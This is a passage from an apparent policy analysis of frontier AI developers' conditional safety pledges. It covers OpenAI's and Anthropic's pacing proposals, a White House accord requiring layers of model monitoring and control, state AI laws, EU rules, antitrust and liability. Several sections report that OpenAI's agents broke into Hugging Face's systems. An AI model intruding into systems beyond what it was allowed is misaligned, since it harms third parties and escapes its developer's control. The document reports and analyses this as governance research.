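In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) quotes the post's two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes, who writes about education and technology, considers the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

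His complaint has some force, because Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but don't say where it should be. They also don't say who would check that developers complied, or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI's proposal does not yet have the precise obligations or court enforcement that the earlier contract between two developers had.

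It does offer a common scale, which the published competitor conditions lack. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gave the *n* words that came next probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, because the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the reciprocal of that is 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure the week before and published the company's own scores.

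A developer can measure perplexity before it releases a model, so a limit could cover the unreleased systems that matter most for a lead clause. But the scores are comparable only if every company tests its models on the same text and none of the models saw that text in training. Perplexity also doesn't measure safeguards, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a model could stay within the limit while becoming more dangerous.

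Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." Taken literally, the first statement is unconditional, like Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it thought AI could not be safe, and it leaves OpenAI to judge when control is at risk. But OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones are not left behind, and the post does not commit OpenAI to a limit that others refuse.

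### What six companies signed at the White House

The shared rules by then were very light. On 29 September, four days after OpenAI's pause, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino, Brockman signed for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic. The other four companies were Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

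The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
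4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

None of these duties depends on what the other signatories do, so Google would still be committed to appointing an auditor even if xAI never appointed one. The text, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, says "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories also accepted the measures whether or not Congress later writes them into law.

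The accord is therefore a set of unilateral commitments that six companies made on the same day. It avoids the main weakness of a lowering clause, since one careless company can't release the others from their promises. But it has no penalties and sets no level of danger at which a company must pause. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters AI companies should police themselves. He had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

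It also does not change existing competitor conditions. The auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether they are strong enough. OpenAI could weaken its biology filters in response to a rival, report the change as its framework requires, and still have all four layers in place. An auditor would then confirm that the weaker filters worked as intended.

The accord could still make conditional restraint easier later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could produce the common definitions that the published clauses lack. Outside audits could also provide the evidence about rivals' safeguards that Anthropic needs for its matching clause. For now, under the accord, the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, so a competitor would see them only if the company chose to share them.

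### How other developers responded

Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord but do not appear to have announced a matching delay by early December. Lotz covered both essays of 30 November and named only Anthropic and OpenAI as slowing down. Less than a week had passed since the essays, which is little time for a large company to reconsider a training schedule, and a company might also delay a model without saying so.

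Chinese developers do not appear to have announced a delay either. Contact so far has been between governments. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe, and Amodei has welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. Neither step limits how fast a company works. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are usually 6 to 12 months behind, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the American lead.

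### Restraint, cost and persuasion

In February, Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause alone. Amodei and Demis Hassabis had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed down alone, without a new rule or a promise from a rival. The strict claim that developers hold back only when their competitors do is therefore false.

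OpenAI's two halts followed serious incidents. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems might stop because of lawsuits and pressure from politicians, even if it cared little about the wider risk. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, but it acted after OpenAI had lost time. The LessWrong user RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that OpenAI had slowed by about as much as Anthropic was now proposing to, and suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind because they found it harder to train on the outputs of American models. If so, Anthropic could slow down a little without losing ground to its competitors. Its lead clause did not require the delay, but the company may have followed similar reasoning.

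A more skeptical explanation is that Anthropic lost little by delaying. Another commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power for their later training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't check this. A third commenter thought that somebody at Anthropic would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. The embedded evaluators could probably find out, if the terms of their access let them look and report.

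*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of the measures using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. In that model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues while pretraining is delayed, so Anthropic can start pretraining in January with better methods.

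The waiting periods have more effect in the same model, provided that companies keep them up while AI takes over more of the research:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They also measure only when capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic said it wanted to protect its next model from theft and align it better. If the company uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that a thief would have exploited, the delay will have been worthwhile even if AI research overall hardly slows. Lifland's estimate of the training delay also excludes the financial cost of moving 100 technical employees and holding back products.

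A developer's restraint can be sincere even if the developer loses little by it. In the earlier assurance game, a developer that lost little by holding back alone needed only a small chance that its rival would hold back too. A delay of a few weeks may be close to that case, while a year-long pause would be much closer to the version in which the developer needed even odds of its rival holding back.

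RogerDearnaley's comment gives rough numbers for the same point. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most advanced systems first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose also that Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, a figure added here for illustration. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 68%. If Anthropic stops for good, that chance falls to 60%. If a short delay reduces Anthropic's chance of being first from 40% to 38%, the delay is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of AI going well under Anthropic's lead from 80% to at least just over 81%.

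A company with these beliefs could refuse to stop alone but still delay alone without contradicting itself. The calculation assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, which they would dispute, and that stopping would not change what governments or other companies do.

Amodei clearly hopes to change what competitors do. He says Anthropic's actions demonstrate its belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. He also describes a "Race to the Top" in which he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Johnson also interprets the pause as a nudge for other frontier companies to call for a larger halt.

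This mechanism is more plausible for some measures than for others. A competitor would give up little by copying a 14-day wait or admitting outside evaluators, and might gain recruits. It is less clear why recruits' preferences would make a company delay its next model if that let Anthropic catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly. Amodei says that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, so the company has to keep advancing to set an example, and this encourages others to advance too. Mowshowitz thinks that is a bad trade if even the industry's best practices are far from adequate. Amodei accepts that a company can lead by example from second place, though less effectively.

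Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown lasting years. If China refused and was determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Unlike Anthropic's matching clause, this conditional strategy starts with restraint. Amodei's six weeks fall far short of what Lifland proposes, and Amodei rejects the initial pause.

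The most convincing explanation for the autumn's delays is that each company was really concerned about safety and thought it could tolerate the setback. The evidence that the delays worked as a signal is much weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals on the same day, but OpenAI had paused two months earlier for its own reasons, and no other leading developer is known to have followed either company. January will be a better test of how far Anthropic is willing to go, because Amodei has said the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic extended its delay while Google and xAI continued training, the decision would be much harder to explain as a gesture that sacrificed little.

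## How the law treats these clauses

Anthropic called its delay in November 2026 voluntary, but California had been holding developers to their published safety promises since the start of 2026. A law that makes a developer follow its own framework may also protect the developer when it uses an exception written into that framework. European rules leave less room for comparisons with rivals. Under competition law, rivals that promise each other restraint may be making an illegal agreement.

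### What California and New York enforce

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The law sets no minimum for any safeguard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own practices and gives public bodies some power to check them.

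New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares SB 53 with that amendment, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
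| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must do | Describe the developer's approach to ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten |
| Material changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Violations | Missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, or failure to follow the framework | The same |
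| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No exception in a developer's framework could have waived that ban, but the amendment removed the ban itself. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

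### A developer uses its lowering clause

Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 has copied OpenAI's marginal risk section into its framework. The developer finds that a rival's model can help novices make a known biological weapon and has weaker filters, so it relaxes its own biology filters.

The exception is part of the framework, so a developer that meets the exception's terms is still complying. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep the stronger filters, and the attorney general could not penalize it under the compliance rule for choosing weaker ones.

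But the law also enforces the clause's conditions. If the developer skipped the public announcement or copied the rival's filters exactly, it would break its own framework and could face a penalty.

A developer with a vaguer clause faces less legal risk. Anthropic's 2024 footnote set no standard of proof and no floor, so it would have given the attorney general fewer terms to enforce. A company with a relative threshold like Meta's might conclude that its model needed no special safeguards. SB 53 therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording, although strict conditions are better for the public.

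The law might not require the developer to report its decision promptly. The 30-day rule covers changes to the framework, and using a clause does not change the framework's text. When a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. Whether weaker filters on an existing model count as a substantial modification depends partly on the framework, which must explain how the developer decides this. In this example the clause itself requires an announcement, but other companies' clauses may not.

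If the developer could not meet the clause's conditions, it could amend the framework instead. SB 53 would require it to publish a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change or the justification. Stating that competitors have weaker filters would probably be enough. The law makes it illegal to break a promise that is still in the framework, but it allows a developer to withdraw one, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

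SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could restrain careless claims about rivals. If a developer announced that it had rigorously confirmed a rival's failings, but its check was right only about 31% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, it would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable.

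### Which baseline and which document

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount what textbooks and search engines already provide, but not what a rival's chatbot provides. New York's law uses the same words. Both states have in effect chosen a pre-AI baseline for dangerous information, so a model's answers can still count toward catastrophic risk even if a carelessly released model already gives similar ones.

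The rule affects which risks a framework must address, but not how strong the safeguards must be. It fits badly with Meta's test, which classes a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Under SB 53, a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, and two companies' models can both do that. An attorney general could argue that a framework built on Meta's test ignores risks the law covers. Meta could reply that the law lets each developer define its own thresholds.

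It can also be unclear which document a developer has to follow. OpenAI's lowering clause is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the newer Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote for regulators. If only the newer document counts as the legal framework, OpenAI can't rely on the clause to excuse a breach, but California can't enforce the clause's conditions either. OpenAI has said the two documents together describe its practices, which makes it harder to argue that the older one has no legal weight. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, so the same question applies to the competitor conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

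### Enforcement so far

The wording of OpenAI's framework has already caused disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. A clause that depends on "comparable" safeguards or a "meaningful" increase in risk would be even more open to dispute.

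In September the group made a second, simpler allegation. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outsider can check whether a document exists much more easily than whether a company has correctly compared its filters with a rival's.

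After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, according to Fortune (2026). If so, OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before development continued. But OpenAI decides when a model is Critical, so the attorney general would first have to challenge that decision. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's separate rules on reporting incidents did not cover the break-in. Those rules mostly apply to deaths, injuries and harm on a catastrophic scale.

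ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these for checking whether a company met its competitor conditions. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation, and one of them might know that nobody had tested the rival's model before the company relaxed its filters.

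The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer that saved $10 million by improperly dropping a safeguard and paid $1 million for one violation would still be $9 million ahead. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the law does not specify. If each of 20 releases were a separate violation, the maximum would be $20 million in California and $58 million in New York.

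### Comparisons with rivals under European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks to areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the European Commission to impose fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

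A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act. The Code treats the security of model weights differently from safety measures such as misuse filters.

A developer does not have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the same exception.

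The exception rests on the same reasoning as Google DeepMind's security clause of September 2025 but is narrower, because Google's clause also covers models about as capable as publicly available ones.

| The rival's model | Does the Code's security commitment still apply? | Could Google DeepMind's clause allow weaker security? |
|---|---|---|
| More capable, with downloadable weights | No | Probably |
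| Equally capable, with downloadable weights | Yes | Yes |
| Equally capable, on the rival's own servers with weaker security | Yes | Arguably |

As a signatory, Google would therefore have to keep the Code's security measures in the last two cases even if its own framework let it relax them.

The Code has no matching exception for safety. Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether developers may compare themselves with competitors when judging safety risks. Under the Code, each developer defines levels of risk, explains which it finds acceptable, and goes ahead only if the risk from its model is acceptable after safeguards. A developer could try to include rivals' models in its definition of acceptable risk, arguing that a danger already present does not come from its own model. But the Act requires it to reduce the risks its model poses, and a risk can come from two models at once.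 The Code's explicit exception for security also suggests that its drafters did not intend one for safety.

The Code bars a developer from proceeding if it judges the risk from its own model unacceptable, even if it is in a close race with a careless rival. A lot depends on how the developer defines "acceptable". Anthropic's Appendix A, by contrast, requires no delay if Anthropic is in such a race.

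The Code allows one formal comparison between models. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, the developer can skip some work, including independent outside evaluation of the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.

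A careless rival's model is unlikely to qualify as the reference model, because the reference must normally have passed through the Code's own assessment with acceptable risks, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. A company knows this about its own earlier models but seldom about a competitor's closed one. The rule also lets the developer do less testing, but not weaken its safeguards. It applies when the developer's model resembles one known to be safe, whereas a lowering clause takes effect because another model is unsafe.

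### When joint restraint becomes an illegal agreement

The first question in US antitrust law is whether companies acted together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay products or limit their quality can be such an agreement. A company that adopts a policy on its own does not break Section 1, even if it expects competitors to follow. A company that publicly invites its rivals to act with it falls between these two cases.

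| Conduct | Example in AI | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | Anthropic delays training its next model | Generally lawful |
| Public invitation | A chief executive offers to delay a release if named rivals do the same | Possibly unlawful even if nobody accepts |
| Agreement on safety standards | Developers adopt the same test for biology filters | Often defensible if the process is fair and the standard has a technical basis |
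| Agreement to hold back products | Developers agree not to release or train stronger models for six months | Serious legal risk without an exemption |

A good motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. An engineers' society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because companies may not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim. They would have a better defense if they showed that the agreement improved their products, for example by giving customers a reliable way to compare safety.

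Government encouragement does not make an agreement legal either. The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that officials' approval gives no immunity unless a law provides for it. The White House accord therefore does not protect its signatories if they use their meetings to agree on release dates. The September letter in which state lawmakers called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" is not an exemption, because a state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the restraint as state policy and actively supervises it.

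European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that bring benefits, if consumers get a fair share of those benefits and the restriction is necessary. In 1999 the Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement on a minimum standard of safety is much easier to defend than one that stops a company from doing better.

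### The Valassis case and conditional promises in public

Valassis and News America were the only two publishers of a type of coupon booklet that came with American Sunday newspapers. In July 2004, after a long price war, Valassis's chief executive described a new strategy on a call with stock analysts. The company would stop trying to win back its former market share and quote higher prices to News America's customers. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, Valassis would cut prices again.

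The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to fix prices. It did not allege that News America had accepted, so it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. It also alleged that investors did not need so much detail. Valassis settled in 2006 and agreed to an order barring such invitations, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

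Valassis's statement resembles in form a conditional AI pledge such as "We will delay our next model if OpenAI and Google delay theirs." In each, a company offers restraint if its rivals respond and threatens to resume competing if they do not.

A pause has a different purpose from higher coupon prices, which benefited the two publishers at their customers' expense. A pause could protect people who are not customers of any AI company. A safety policy also informs users, investors and governments, as well as competitors, about when a company will stop. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, so a developer has a much better explanation for disclosing its plans than Valassis had. These differences would help the developer but may not be enough, because a delay still deprives customers of a product and could raise the price of existing ones.

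The risk varies with the clause. OpenAI's lowering clause contains no request that anyone hold back. Anthropic's matching clause concerns safeguards that rivals already have, although it can lead to a delay. The conditional pause that Stop The AI Race asked chief executives to promise is closer to the conduct in Valassis. Stating such a promise in general terms is safer than naming competitors, dates and models, because definite terms make it look more like an offer to collude. But definite terms also make a conditional promise effective, and the earlier contract between two developers worked because it had them.

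A developer can reduce its legal risk by appealing to the government instead of its rivals. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, even if the legislation would limit competition. Amodei's legislative proposals and the petition that AI employees signed in July are therefore much safer legally than a private agreement with the same aim.

Competition law also affects how companies check on each other. If OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged forecasts of when their next models would be ready, an enforcer could see the exchange as evidence of an agreement, and in Europe the exchange itself might be unlawful. Using an independent evaluator to answer only one agreed question, as suggested earlier, would reduce this risk.

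### Proposals for an exemption

In June 2023 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause related work too. They described four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They named antitrust law as a major obstacle. It is most serious for the agreement and the shared auditor, because both depend on developers agreeing with each other, and least serious for the legal requirement, because developers would be obeying the law.

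Congress could base an antitrust exemption on existing laws. One law already gives research ventures and standards bodies lighter antitrust treatment if they notify the government. It excludes most agreements on marketing and distribution, so it would help developers design a common test but probably not delay a release together. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and giving them a defense against antitrust claims for actions within an approved plan. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

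An AI exemption on that pattern could let developers agree on safeguards, tests and the length of a pause, with officials present and a fixed end date. It should not let them agree on prices, customers or a maximum level of safety. The Justice Department can also say in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers could still sue for three times their losses. No exemption for joint AI pauses appears to have become law by early December 2026.

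### Liability after a developer lowers a safeguard

People harmed by an AI model could also sue its developer for negligence, which generally means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Following a framework does not protect the developer from these claims, because California and New York state that their AI laws do not limit other legal remedies.

Williams and colleagues argue that a developer is especially exposed to liability if it recognizes a risk, adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor. The developer would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable when its own documents describe that harm. OpenAI's clause would add to the evidence because it requires the company to announce the change and assess the overall risk. A developer with such a clause would break its own framework if it weakened a safeguard without announcing it, and a court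 could still order it to hand over its internal assessments.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, uses OpenAI's own warnings against it. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. OpenAI's alleged failures did not involve a competitor condition, and no court has yet ruled on them, but the same reasoning would apply to a safeguard that a company dropped to match a rival.

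The developer might answer that its safeguards were normal for the industry. Courts consider industry custom but are not bound by it. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time. The court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

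The developer's other defense is the marginal risk argument, that the harm would have happened anyway because the attacker could have used the rival's model. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct. If the attacker would certainly have succeeded with the rival's model, the developer may seem to have made no difference.

Williams and colleagues use asbestos to explain why this defense can fail. Suppose a worker spends time at five mines, none of which protects its workers, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If one mine had taken precautions, the other four would still have caused the disease. Each owner can therefore argue that their mine's lack of precautions made no difference, and if courts accepted this from all five, nobody would be liable. Some courts drop the "but for" test in such cases and hold every contributor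 responsible.

The comparison fits best when several models contribute to one injury, as when an attacker uses one to plan a crime and another to write the code. It fits less well when the attacker uses only one developer's model and a rival's was available. That difference may not help the developer, because the court would be considering a model that was actually used in the crime. Even if a company can describe its share of the risk before a release as a small change in probability, the victims of an attack may have a record of the conversation in which its model helped the attacker.

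New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify when that defense should succeed. A developer that had lowered its safeguards because of a rival could blame the rival in court, but its own announcement of the change would show that it knew about the danger and chose to offer less protection.
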